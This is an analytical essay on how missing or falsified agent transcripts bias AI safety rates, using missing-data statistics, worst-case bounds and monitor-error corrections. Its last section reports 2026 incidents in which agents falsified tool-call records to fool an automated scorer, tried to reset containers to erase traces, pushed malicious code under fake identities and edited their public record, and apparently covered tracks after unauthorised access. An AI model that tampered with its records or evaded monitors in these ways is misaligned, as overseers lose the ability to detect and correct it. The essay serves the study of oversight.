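With 60 bad runs among the missing 1,000, q is 6% and the true rate is 1%. The selection model describes the same fleet with capture rates of 0.40 for bad runs and 0.90 for good ones. To use it, engineers must estimate how much more often a bad run loses its log, which someone who knows how containers crash may be able to do. A pattern-mixture model instead requires an estimate of q, the share of missing runs that were bad. This is harder to judge, but it makes the gap in the evidence obvious because no transcript bears on q.

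Molenberghs and colleagues prove that data are MAR exactly when missing values follow the same distribution as recorded ones, given all the other recorded data. For the fleet, this means that missing security tests must be bad as often as recorded security tests, and missing coding runs as often as recorded coding runs.

A third approach, the shared-parameter model, assumes that some hidden feature of each case affects both the outcome and whether the record of it is lost. For example, an impossible task might lead an agent both to misbehave and to overrun its log. This model would be a natural choice there if nobody recorded how hard the tasks were.

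### What the surviving records can rule out

Observed data can be evidence against MCAR. In the fleet with the storage rule, 5% of coding runs and 30% of security tests have no transcript. With thousands of runs of each type, chance can't plausibly explain this difference, so the data are not MCAR. Equal loss rates would not have proved that the data were MCAR, because bad runs could still be missing transcripts more often than other runs of the same type.

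No such check separates MAR from MNAR. Suppose an analyst finds those same 9,000 transcripts, with 19 bad coding runs and 56 bad security tests, but doesn't know why the others are missing. At least three quite different fleets could have left exactly these records:

| How records were lost | Bad runs among 400 missing coding runs | Bad runs among 600 missing security tests | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
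| Bad runs never lost their record | 0 | 0 | 0.75% |
| Loss depended only on the type of task | 1 | 24 | 1.00% |
| Bad runs lost their records more often | 5 | 120 | 2.00% |

Only the middle row is MAR. A larger fleet would not help, since it would add missing runs along with recorded ones.

Molenberghs and colleagues prove that every MNAR model has a MAR counterpart that fits the recorded data exactly as well but may give a different answer about the missing cases. They start with any MNAR model fitted to incomplete data and rewrite it in pattern-mixture form. One factor in that form describes the missing values given the recorded ones, and the recorded data contain no information about it. They replace this factor with the one that MAR implies. Both factors sum to 1 over all possible missing values, so the replacement doesn't change the fit.

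The results of published tests of MAR against MNAR depend on assumptions about the complete data. Suppose a monitor gives each run a suspicion score, and very few of the recorded scores are high. An analyst who assumes that the full set of scores is symmetrical will conclude that high-scoring runs have gone missing. But the recorded scores could look the same if the full set were lopsided and high-scoring runs were no more likely to go missing than others.

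Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a survey of 2,074 Slovenians, taken a month before Slovenia voted on independence from Yugoslavia. Many people answered "don't know". Staying at home counted as a no, so the aim was to estimate the share who would both attend and vote yes. Using only complete answers gave 92.8%. Nine models with different assumptions about the missing answers gave estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%, and some that fit the recorded answers perfectly gave very different estimates for the missing ones. The MAR counterparts of the perfectly fitting models all gave 89.2%, and the actual result was 88.5%.

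They take this as support for using MAR as the main analysis. That seems reasonable for surveys of this kind, but the result is weak evidence about agent logs. An undecided voter's answer goes missing for many reasons, whereas misbehaviour can directly destroy its own record. The Slovenian vote also revealed the right answer, and a fleet of agents usually has no equivalent.

### Drawing the causes of a loss

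If analysts can't settle the question from the records, they have to argue from how the data were lost. Mohan and Pearl do this with missingness graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable with missing values has a second node, its missingness node, for whether the value was recorded. Their example is a school survey of age, gender and obesity in which some pupils don't report their weight. If pupils lose their questionnaires by accident, no arrow points to obesity's missingness node, and the data are MCAR. If teenagers of certain ages refuse to answer, an arrow runs to that node from age, which the school already knows, and the data are MAR. If obese pupils are embarrassed to answer, an arrow runs to it from obesity itself, and the data are MNAR.

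For agent logs, an arrow from the type of task to R gives MAR. An arrow from Y to R gives MNAR, as does a hidden common cause of Y and R, such as an unrecorded impossible task. The diagram's biggest practical advantage is probably that an engineer who has never heard of conditional independence can look at it and say whether an arrow is missing. But its accuracy depends on what that engineer knows.

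Graphs also help analysts work out which quantities they can still recover, meaning estimate correctly given enough data. When a variable's value affects whether it is recorded and nothing else is known, recovery is impossible. In Mohan and Pearl's example, the very rich and the very poor hide their incomes in a survey, so no method can recover the true distribution of income from the answers, however many people respond.

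Recovery can become possible again with a second variable that is always on file. Mohan and Pearl show this for job candidates whose work experience is known but whose income may be missing. The same algebra works for the fleet that lost 60 of its 100 bad runs. Suppose a network device outside the container notes whether each run contacted an outside address. Among runs with transcripts, 32 of the 40 bad ones did so (80%), as did 448 of the 8,960 others (5%). Across all 10,000 runs the device noted 575 contacts, or 5.75%. If p is the true rate of misbehaviour, then

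$$0.0575 = 0.80\,p + 0.05\,(1 - p), \qquad \text{so} \quad p = 0.01.$$

The calculation recovers the true 1% even though most of the bad runs have no transcript. It assumes that contacting an outside address does not itself affect whether the record survives, which is why the graph has no arrow between the two. A safeguard that ends a run when the agent gets online could break this assumption if runs that end early tend to lose their records. Suppose 10% of the ordinary runs with missing records had made contact, instead of 5%. The device would have recorded 622 contacts, and the same formula would give 1.6%.

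Mohan and Pearl also say that MAR has testable implications. This seems to contradict Molenberghs and colleagues because Mohan and Pearl define MAR in terms of whole variables, which is stricter than Rubin's definition when several variables have gaps. Suppose some runs lack a transcript and others lack a network log. Under the stricter definition, within each type of task, the surviving network logs should look the same whether or not the transcript survived. If the runs without transcripts contacted outside addresses much more often, the stricter version of MAR is false. Companies could easily run this check, but passing it would not prove that the transcripts went missing at random.

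### What assuming MAR commits an analyst to

Economists face a version of this problem when they use AI models to label large collections of text. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) treats the correct labels as missing data. An AI model labels every document, people carefully label a small sample, and the analyst uses the sample to estimate and remove the model's average error. The situation is similar when a monitor scores every stored transcript and staff check a few.

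The method can work with a very inaccurate model, although the result is then less precise. It requires MAR, which here means that the documents people checked must be comparable to the unchecked ones after adjusting for the variables on file. Staff must also apply the same written criteria throughout, and every kind of document must have some chance of selection. In the basic version, the analyst knows those chances because they set them.

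These requirements are easy to break by accident. Dell and Rambachan warn against choosing documents by keyword, a common shortcut when the topic is rare, because documents without the keywords then can't be selected. A company that checks only transcripts containing words like "delete" or "password" learns nothing about its monitor's errors on the rest. Even a random sample can become biased if reviewers skip the longest transcripts, since long runs may well be worse.

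If a second AI monitor replaces the human check, agreement between the two monitors may only mean that they make the same mistakes. In principle, the error rates of three or more monitors can be estimated without human labels, provided that their errors are independent given the truth about each run. Dell and Rambachan doubt that this condition holds, because the leading models have similar designs and training data, and studies find that they often fail on the same items.

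Lost logs are a harder case than missing labels. A document without a human label still exists, so an AI model can guess its label and someone can read it later. Neither is possible for a run with no transcript. In Dell and Rambachan's setting, researchers can also make MAR true by design by choosing at random which documents to check. Nobody chooses which containers crash, so a company with 600 missing security tests has to defend MAR by explaining what caused the loss. If it reports a fleet-wide rate of 1% from the surviving 9,000 transcripts, it is claiming that about 24 of those 600 tests were bad.

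## How far missing records can shift a safety rate

A log that covers 97% of a fleet's runs can still understate the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of five if bad runs are much more likely to lose their records. A company rarely knows whether bad runs lose their records more often, but it can calculate how wrong its safety rate would be under different assumptions about the missing runs, and which rates its records rule out.

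### Two capture rates and one observed rate

Let p be the true rate of misbehaviour, and c1 and c0 the capture rates of bad and good runs, as before. A share p × c1 of all runs are bad and on record, and a share (1 − p) × c0 are good and on record. Staff can see only these two groups, so even a perfect monitor would give them

$$\text{observed rate} = \frac{p\,c_1}{p\,c_1 + (1-p)\,c_0}$$

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 runs in the made-up fleet are bad, c1 is 0.2 and c0 is 0.98. Then 20 of the 100 bad runs and 9,702 of the 9,900 good ones leave a record. The log covers 9,722 runs, or 97% of the fleet. The safety rate calculated from the log is 20 in 9,722, or 0.21%, while the true rate is 1%.

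The formula is simpler with odds, meaning the number of bad runs for each good run:

$$\frac{p\,c_1}{(1-p)\,c_0} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{c_1}{c_0}$$

The observed odds equal the true odds times c1/c0. In the fleet, the true odds are 1 to 99 and c1/c0 is about 0.204, so the observed odds are 1 to 485. When misbehaviour is rare, odds and rates are nearly equal, so the observed rate is roughly the true rate times c1/c0.

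The bias depends only on this ratio, so a company that lost half its transcripts by chance would still see a rate of about 1%. Medical researchers use the same ratio when patients drop out of trials. *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials* describes a "response probability ratio", proposed by Magder, which divides the chance of having data on patients who had an event by the chance of having data on patients who did not.

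Adding more runs makes the wrong rate look more certain. With 20 bad runs on record, a 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.13% to 0.32%, which already excludes the true rate. With ten million runs and the same capture rates, the interval shrinks to between 0.203% and 0.209%. A similar pattern appeared in two 2021 surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India, which *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares with official records. The larger survey had a median sample of 25,000 and an average error of 37%, while the smaller had a median sample of 2,700 and an average error of 14%.

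### Comparisons that come out backwards

A biased rate might still help compare two agents if the bias were the same for both. Suppose version A of an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs and version B in 2%. Both leave usable records of 98% of their good runs. But version B works on longer tasks whose logs often overflow, so it leaves usable records of only 20% of its bad runs, compared with 80% for version A.

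| Out of 10,000 runs each | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 100 | 200 |
| Bad runs on record | 80 | 40 |
| Good runs on record | 9,702 | 9,604 |
| Share of all runs on record | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| Observed rate | 0.82% | 0.41% |

The company would conclude that version B is twice as safe, when it is half as safe. The two logs are almost equally complete, so checking completeness would not reveal the problem. With these numbers, version B looks safer whenever its log records fewer than about 40% of its bad runs.

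The same thing can happen to one agent over time. If engineers repair the fleet's logging and c1 rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the safety rate goes from 0.21% to 0.82% even though the agent behaves as before. A manager judged on that rate therefore has a reason not to repair the logging.

Published data on AI incidents have this weakness too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, notes that several of its data series, including Anthropic's count of banned accounts, reflect investment in trust-and-safety tools. A company that looks harder for abuse will ban more accounts. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) likewise warns that its counts do not estimate how risky each vendor is.

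### Monitors that miss recorded misbehaviour

The example so far assumes that the monitor catches every bad run that leaves a record. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined AI judges that check transaction agents in real use and measured a recall of about 0.2, or roughly one defect pattern caught in five. If the fleet's monitor has the same recall, it flags only four of the 20 bad runs that leave a record, out of 100 bad runs in total. The dashboard then shows a rate of 0.04%, about one twenty-fourth of the true rate.

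*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters between an AI incident and a public database, including whether anyone detects the harm, recognises AI as the cause and reports it. Losses compound across these filters, so if each let through 80% of the cases that reached it, only about 26% of incidents would end up in the database.

Analysts can correct for a monitor's errors if they know how often it makes them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

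$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{f + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here f is the share of transcripts that the monitor flagged, q1 is its recall, and q0 is the share of good transcripts that it correctly passes. Suppose the fleet's monitor has a recall of 0.2 and wrongly flags one good transcript in 1,000. It will flag about 14 of the 9,722 transcripts, about ten of them wrongly, so f is 0.14%. The formula then gives a rate of 0.21%. This is correct for the recorded runs but only a fifth of the true rate for all runs, because the formula corrects for the monitor's errors but not for the missing records.

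The correction is also fragile when misbehaviour is rare. If the company believed that its monitor wrongly flagged 1.4 good transcripts in 1,000 instead of one, the corrected rate would fall almost to zero. *Catching One in Five* calculates that if a judge reports a defect rate of 10%, the true rate is 29% to 56%. It treats this range as an order-of-magnitude illustration, partly because its recall figure counts patterns of defects, while the formula needs recall for single turns of a conversation. The judge flagged nothing in one of the paper's datasets, and reweighting cannot recover the true rate from zero flags.

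### When the log shows no incidents

Companies like to report that they observed no incidents. Medical researchers interpret such results with the rule of three: if an event never occurs among n cases, the 95% upper limit for its rate is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials, but tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects.

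With no bad runs among 9,722 transcripts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the rate of bad runs. That limit assumes the transcripts are a fair sample of all runs. If bad runs leave records only a fifth as often as good ones, the limit rises to 0.15%, and if the monitor also catches only one in five of the recorded bad runs, it rises to 0.75%. When very few bad runs are recorded, a clean log is weak evidence of safety. If only one bad run in 100 leaves a usable record, a fleet with 100 bad runs has a 37% chance of leaving no record of any of them.

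A nearly complete log limits how high the true rate can be, but that limit may still be higher than a company would accept. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglaries: if 99% of a city's residents report none, that is better evidence of a low rate than if only 10% of residents report at all. In the first case, burglary must be at least fairly rare. But if all 9,722 transcripts were clean, the 278 missing runs could still all be bad, which would make the true rate 2.78%.

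### Worst-case bounds

The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends starting with no assumption at all about why data are missing. For the fleet with 20 bad runs on record, the pattern-mixture formula, with q as the rate among missing runs, gives

$$\text{true rate} = 0.9722 \times 0.2057\% + 0.0278 \times q$$

With no assumption about the loss, q could be anything from 0% to 100%. If none of the 278 missing runs was bad, the fleet had 20 bad runs, a rate of 0.20%. If all of them were bad, it had 298, a rate of 2.98%. The gap between these worst-case bounds, 2.78 percentage points, equals the share of runs that are missing, whatever the size of the fleet.

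Dividing the 20 flags by all 10,000 runs, as a dashboard might, gives the lower bound because it counts every missing run as clean. *DAAF* (2026), which describes a system for locating failures in AI agents, tested how a similar practice affects failure detection. It measured AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random failure above a random success, where 50% is no better than guessing. On one test set, AUROC was 48% when the researchers filled in a zero for an unavailable signal, compared with 74% when they marked the signal as missing or filled in the average.

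Worst-case bounds are too wide to be useful when most of the data are missing. The statistician William Cochran helped to propose a related approach in 1954 but had turned against it by 1977 because the bounds were too wide. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) calculated bounds for three places early in the pandemic, and all were more than 98 percentage points wide because hardly anyone had taken a test. The share of data missing from agent logs varies a lot. A 2.78-point gap is narrow enough to be informative, but if METR's estimate of 75% to 94% for one kind of OpenAI traffic also applied to runs, the bounds would be at least 6 to 25 points wide.

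Manski replies to such complaints that wide bounds accurately reflect weak evidence. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions but make them harder to believe, a trade-off he calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". In his view, the assumption that data are missing at random is rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments.

The bounds also assume that the company knows how many runs there were and that the verdicts on recorded runs are right. The first assumption may fail if engineers can start agents from private scripts. As for the second, if the monitor could have missed half of the bad runs on record, there could be 40 of them instead of 20, and the upper bound rises to 3.18%.

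A mild assumption sometimes narrows the bounds a great deal. The COVID-19 researchers lowered their upper bound by assuming that people who took a test were more likely to have the virus than those who didn't. With agents, the natural assumption is that missing runs are probably at least as likely to involve misbehavior as recorded ones. That raises the fleet's lower bound only slightly, from 0.200% to 0.206%, and leaves the upper bound unchanged.

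Comparing groups of runs can narrow the bounds further. Suppose a scheduler randomly assigns 5,000 runs to each of two data centres, so both should have about the same true rate. The first has 18 bad runs on record and 40 runs missing, which gives bounds of 0.36% and 1.16%. The second has two bad runs on record and 238 missing, which gives bounds of 0.04% and 4.80%. Apart from chance differences, the true rate must fall within both ranges, so it lies between 0.36% and 1.16%. Manski describes the same method for patients of different doctors. The method fails if staff send the riskier jobs to one of the centres.

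Srivastava and Sah (2026) also propose worst-case bounds, for public data on AI incidents, in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*. They want to know whether more automation leads to more harm, but note that databases favour highly visible incidents. They suggest using Manski's bounds to find how much of an apparent link this bias could explain, with an interval that widens as the unreported share grows. They leave the calculation to future work. It will be difficult because nobody has a list of all AI deployments or knows what share of incidents goes unreported. A company with a reliable count of its own runs could calculate such bounds much more easily.

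### Trying different capture rates

Between the worst case and the assumption of random loss, an analyst can try a range of values for c1/c0 and see how the answer changes. This is called sensitivity analysis. For the fleet, dividing the observed odds by each assumed ratio gives the true odds:

| Assumed c1/c0 | Implied true rate | Share of the 278 missing runs that were bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% | 0.2% |
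| 0.5 | 0.41% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 0.82% | 22% |
| 0.204 | 1.00% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 2.02% | 65% |
| 0.067 | 2.98% | 100% |

Ratios below 0.067 are impossible here. A ratio of 0.05, for instance, would require 376 bad runs among the missing ones, but only 278 runs are missing. The number of missing runs therefore limits how biased the rate can be, although it can't determine which value in the table is correct.

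The wording of the assumption can affect whether it sounds believable. *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials* favours comparing the odds of an event among missing patients with the odds among observed patients, because this measure can't produce impossible probabilities. In the fleet with a true rate of 1%, the odds of misbehaviour are 196 times as high among missing runs as among recorded ones. That sounds far-fetched, but "bad runs leave a record a fifth as often as good ones" describes the same fleet and sounds quite possible. Reporting both is probably best.

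Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, shows how to vary the loss of records and the detector's errors together. For COVID-19, he assumed one range for the share of infections a test detects and another for how strongly infection affects the odds of taking a test. Infected people were more likely to take one, whereas bad runs are less likely to leave a record. Stoye's formula also covers that case, which he illustrates with a test that carries a stigma. Suppose the fleet's monitor flags 20 transcripts, all correctly, its recall is between 0.5 and 1, and c1/c0 is between 0.2 and 1. The same kind of calculation puts the true rate between 0.21% and 2.02%.

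Stoye also warns against assumptions that partly determine the answer in advance. In earlier work on COVID-19 infection rates, Manski and Molinari assumed that between 60% and 90% of negative tests were correct. With that assumption, no data could have brought their upper bound on infections below 40%. An auditor who assumed that 10% to 40% of missing runs were bad would make a similar mistake, because the assumption implies about 28 bad runs in the fleet before anyone has read a transcript. Assumptions about capture rates are safer, since engineers can judge them from how the logging works.

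Usually some runs go missing for reasons related to what the agent did and others for unrelated reasons, and nobody knows which are which. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2026) narrows the bounds by assuming a limit on the share of informative losses, meaning the first kind. If half of the fleet's 278 missing runs were lost for unrelated reasons, that half should be bad about as often as recorded runs. The worst case is then that the other 139 were all bad, which lowers the upper bound from 2.98% to 1.59%. But if the company wrongly decided that 200 of the losses were unrelated to what the agent did, the upper bound would be 0.98%, just under the true rate of 1%.

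### The tipping point

An analyst who doesn't want to choose a value for c1/c0 can start from the release decision instead. Suppose the company will release its agent only if the true rate is no higher than 0.5%, which means at most 50 bad runs in the fleet. The log already contains 20, so the rate exceeds the limit if at least 31 of the 278 missing runs, about 11%, are bad. That happens if bad runs leave records less than about 41% as often as good ones.

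Whether 11% is plausible depends on why the runs are missing. If a disk fault caused the loss, the release looks safe, because 11% is more than 50 times the rate among recorded runs. But 11% is fairly plausible if agents sometimes crash their own containers by deleting files.

Clinical trials use tipping points in the same way. The ETHOS trial compared inhaled treatments for chronic lung disease and found fewer deaths with a three-drug inhaler than with a two-drug one. *Reduced All-Cause Mortality in the ETHOS Trial* reports that researchers didn't know whether 30 patients were alive after a year, including ten in the three-drug group and five in the two-drug group. Even if eight of those ten had died the day after contact ended and all five in the two-drug group had lived, the difference in deaths would still have been statistically significant.

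The trial also shows that recovering lost records can make a finding more secure than any reanalysis of the original data could. In the original data, the risk of death in the three-drug group would have had to rise six- or sevenfold after patients left the trial for the difference to lose significance. After researchers traced more of the patients, it would have had to rise more than 227-fold.

### How suspicious is a missing run?

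The same two capture rates give the chance that a run without a record was bad:

$$P(Y=1 \mid R=0) = \frac{p\,(1-c_1)}{p\,(1-c_1) + (1-p)(1-c_0)}$$

Records are missing for 80 bad runs and 198 good ones, so a run with a missing record has an 80 in 278 chance of being bad, or 29%. That is 29 times the 1% chance for a run picked at random from the whole fleet.

Suppose engineers improve the logging so that good runs lose their records 0.1% of the time instead of 2%, but bad runs still lose theirs 80% of the time. About ten good runs are now missing along with the 80 bad ones. The log is over 99% complete, but the published safety rate is still only 0.20%. The repair does make each missing record a much better reason to investigate. Most investigations of the original 278 missing runs would have ended at a harmless fault, whereas 89% of the 90 runs now missing are ones in which an agent misbehaved.

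Calculating the 89% requires p and c1, which the company doesn't know. But engineers who are confident that ordinary faults lose one record in 1,000 would expect ten missing runs in 10,000, so finding 90 should worry them regardless of what the dashboard shows.

### Dropping events at random

In *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) randomly deleted tool events to test how gaps affect a score that links sessions in which the same attacker targeted different AI agents. The score uses the sequence of tools the agents called and the wording of the prompts. On the main set of 2,000 sessions, its AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.792 when they deleted 30% of tool events, and to 0.757 when they deleted 50%. On two smaller sets, it barely changed.

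Park and colleagues' results do not show that safety monitoring can tolerate losing half its logs. The score ranks pairs of sessions by whether they share an attacker, and does not detect misbehaviour. They also kept at least one event in every session, so no session was lost entirely. In one of the smaller sets, sessions had only about two events each, so there was little to drop.

When events are dropped at random, each has the same chance of being lost. If a bad run contains five incriminating events and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all five disappear only 3% of the time. But if the agent crashes its container, the records of all five can be lost at once. Whole runs can also go missing selectively, as 80 of the fleet's 100 bad runs did.

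The test also gives evidence that which data are missing matters more than how much is missing. On the two smaller sets, removing the prompt text lowered the AUC from 0.704 to 0.581 and from 0.664 to 0.564, far more than dropping half of all tool events did. Park and colleagues advise anyone using real logs to report how complete they are. That is sensible, but a single completeness figure can mislead, since it would have been 97% for the fleet with the fivefold error. A more demanding test would start with runs that people have already labelled, delete 80% of the bad ones and 2% of the good ones, and compare the monitor's rate with the true one.

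## Agents that delete or falsify their own records

In the examples so far, capture rates depended on engineering factors, such as how often a container crashes or how much of a log the system keeps. If an agent can delete or falsify its own records, c1 also depends on the agent's goals and abilities, so it can fall from one month to the next even if the logging stays the same. Several investigations in 2026 found agents trying to delete or falsify their records. Most of the known attempts failed, but nobody knows how many others succeeded unnoticed.

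### What the Hugging Face transcripts contain

The largest body of evidence comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. About 1,200 agents found the shared message board, and nearly all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts Wijk and colleagues studied came from agents that had used it.

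Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce a correct flag without breaking into anything. They didn't expect that to be enough, because they had concluded from a paper describing the test that an automated scorer would read each transcript and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. Agents whose transcripts already showed a flag obtained that way called themselves "poisoned". They wanted to stage a success that looked genuine and remove the evidence of the earlier cheating.

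The agents altered their records to get past this check, but OpenAI had never set it up. An agent could have submitted the flag and passed without altering anything.

A classifier found clear interest in tampering among at least 20% of the agents. Earlier searches found it in around 50%, but they used looser criteria and also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer. Far fewer agents succeeded in tampering. At least 96 transcripts (7%) contain falsified tool calls, in which the command or result shown differs from what really happened. In one typical trial, a command that should have printed one word appeared to print another.

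These counts are probably too low. The search missed falsified results in the transcript of the agent that started the board, and Wijk and colleagues expect the true share to be somewhat higher. But the 7% applies only to agents that discovered the board. If none of the others falsified anything, the share among all the agents in the test would be below 1%. Nobody has published a similar review of the other agents' transcripts.

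Tampering also spread quickly. The board opened on the evening of 8 July, and by the end of the next day at least 30 runs had falsified a result. At least a dozen agents helped develop the methods, and nearly a hundred copied them. The usual confidence intervals treat runs as independent, but when agents can share a method, c1 can fall for hundreds of runs at once.

The agents' written reasoning is the main evidence of their motive. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, an agent that wrote about altering its transcript was trying to fool the automated scorer, not a person. Agents often discussed getting past automated security checks, but they discussed hiding from people only rarely and weakly. They also showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. One possible explanation is that the agents learned that graders ignore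 this reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train its models on it.

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting people to what other agents were doing, and none of those agents did so.

### Why erasing the past was harder

The agents' methods could disguise their later actions, but setting up those methods left traces earlier in the same transcript. To remove those traces, or the evidence of an improperly obtained flag, an agent would have had to change entries the system had already stored.

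Many agents tried to delete or falsify their own records. Some edited or deleted log files inside their own containers, but this didn't affect the real transcripts, which OpenAI's systems recorded separately. The agents usually understood this, and a few went ahead anyway in case it helped. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent changed an earlier entry in a stored transcript.

A container reset wipes the most recent part of a transcript, and some agents deliberately tried to cause one. There is no evidence that they succeeded by 13 July, the last day the investigation covered, but a successful attempt could have erased the evidence that it happened. The investigators are still fairly confident that none succeeded, because the agents discussed their attempts on the message board, which resets did not affect, and their messages describe a long run of failures. The investigators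 are less sure about the following days, when agents gained access to more of OpenAI's systems.

A company can lose records even when tampering fails. One run ended about 22 seconds after the agent first falsified a result, probably because the agent had made a fatal mistake. On the evening of 9 July, seven agents' runs ended within five minutes, more than in any other five minutes of the surrounding 16 hours. Another agent had noticed that volunteers for a tampering experiment were going silent and told the rest to stop. The investigators did not confirm that the experiment ended those runs. If it did, the volunteers' transcripts broke off early, much as they would have after a power fault.

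The investigators also had to use AI agents to read most of the material, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. These readers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack. They tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a malicious code change with an innocent-looking label but did not make clear that the label was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies, but they weren't confident they would have detected one.

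For now, falsified records probably have little direct effect on a safety rate. If agents falsified the records of seven of the 100 bad runs in the made-up fleet well enough to look clean, and every other record was accurate, the rate would fall from 1% to 0.93%. Doubt about which records are accurate has a larger effect on the worst-case upper bound. In the fleet with 278 missing runs, if staff also suspected that 7% of the 9,722 surviving transcripts were false but didn't know which ones, that bound would rise from 2.98% to about 9.8%.

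### Public traces in Britain and Australia

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes an agent that altered a record other people relied on. Across 122 test runs, the institute found 19 actions against real people or organisations, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code.

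The agent was trying to fool a person here, so the finding that agents rarely try to hide from people may not hold beyond the Hugging Face incident. But the agent edited its public activity, not AISI's transcript. AISI could still report what the agent had considered doing next, which suggests that the transcript survived. Someone who saw only the public page might have found nothing wrong.

AISI discovered this through its security team, not by reading transcripts. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, the team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI had no real-time monitor on the evaluation and is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that went unnoticed.

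Experts disagree about what to conclude from the case about agents in general. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who thinks the agents simply did what people had set them up to do: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, takes the behaviour more seriously because it has appeared in models from several developers, even though those developers have strong financial reasons to prevent it. If Mitchell is right, altered records should occur mostly in security tests, and a company could worry less about its ordinary coding runs. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or whether the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

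An investigation of Australian government websites shows how hard it can be to establish a motive without OpenAI's logs. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a health statistics portal in June. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues then spent 48 hours examining public traces of OpenAI agents' activity between March and September (*Rogue Agents Investigation*, 2026). The agents seem to have begun with ordinary research, such as looking up prescription figures. Some reached staging environments, which are test copies of websites that the public isn't meant to see. The investigators could not rule out that agents had seen sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods left records erased or inaccessible.

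The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) adds that Asymmetric Security, the investigators' firm, could not determine whether the cover-up was deliberate. That caution seems right. One agent used a temporary mailbox that deleted itself after 48 hours, which could have been an attempt to destroy evidence, but the agent may simply have needed an email address and picked a service that gives them out freely. People also deleted some of the evidence. The investigators reproduce an agent's wiki post from a saved copy, the only one left after a wiki administrator removed the page.

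Even the original offence is in dispute. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that the portal's own code had directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may not have needed to hack anything. At that point neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. Four days later OpenAI apologised for its agents' unauthorised access (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). OpenAI's own transcripts might explain why the records disappeared, if they are complete and include the agents' reasoning.

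An expired mailbox has the same effect on the safety rate whatever the agent intended, because it lowers c1 by the same amount. Intent matters more for predicting later rates, because accidental losses should stay about as common as the services that cause them, while deliberate concealment will probably become more effective as agents become more capable.

### Forty-four incidents with the evidence intact

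METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the best available collection of known cases, listed 44 as of June 2026 in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both went beyond its task and deceived someone about it, and in five its deception could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if companies had applied it. In late August OpenAI reported similar findings from its internal tests, in which models had sometimes tried and failed to erase or modify their own logs, according to The Straits Times.

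An agent that erased its evidence effectively would be unlikely to appear on such a list. Of the 44 incidents, 18 came from METR's own tests and 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's reports on its new models. Companies shared the other two anonymously. Many of the incidents probably came to light because a person or a monitor read a transcript that still contained the evidence. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or report.

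None of the 44 cases involved erased evidence. If they were a random sample of all incidents, the rule of three would put the share with erased evidence below about 7%. But if such incidents were only a tenth as likely as others to reach the list, the share could be as high as about 42%. Neither figure is a serious estimate, since the list was never a random sample. The difference between them shows how much under-reporting could matter. The catalogue is therefore stronger evidence that clumsy concealment is common than that effective concealment is rare.

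The Hugging Face investigation supports the reassuring view more strongly. Wijk and colleagues argue that the crude trials they found fall far short of tampering that could erase all trace of itself. If agents had been getting closer to that, some partly successful attempts should have turned up, and none did. The argument works best when many agents are trying and their skill improves gradually, as seems to have happened in July. It would be weaker for a single, much more capable agent that succeeded on its first attempt.

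The objection applies less to cases discovered without reading a transcript. At AISI, the alarm came from network traffic, which would have looked just as unusual if the agent had wiped its transcript. Staff then opened the records and found the evidence there. That is only one case, but a company could build a proper sample by taking every incident that first appeared in network logs, bills or outside complaints and publishing the share with complete transcripts. The sample would still leave out any agent that kept its actions out of both its own log and the other records.

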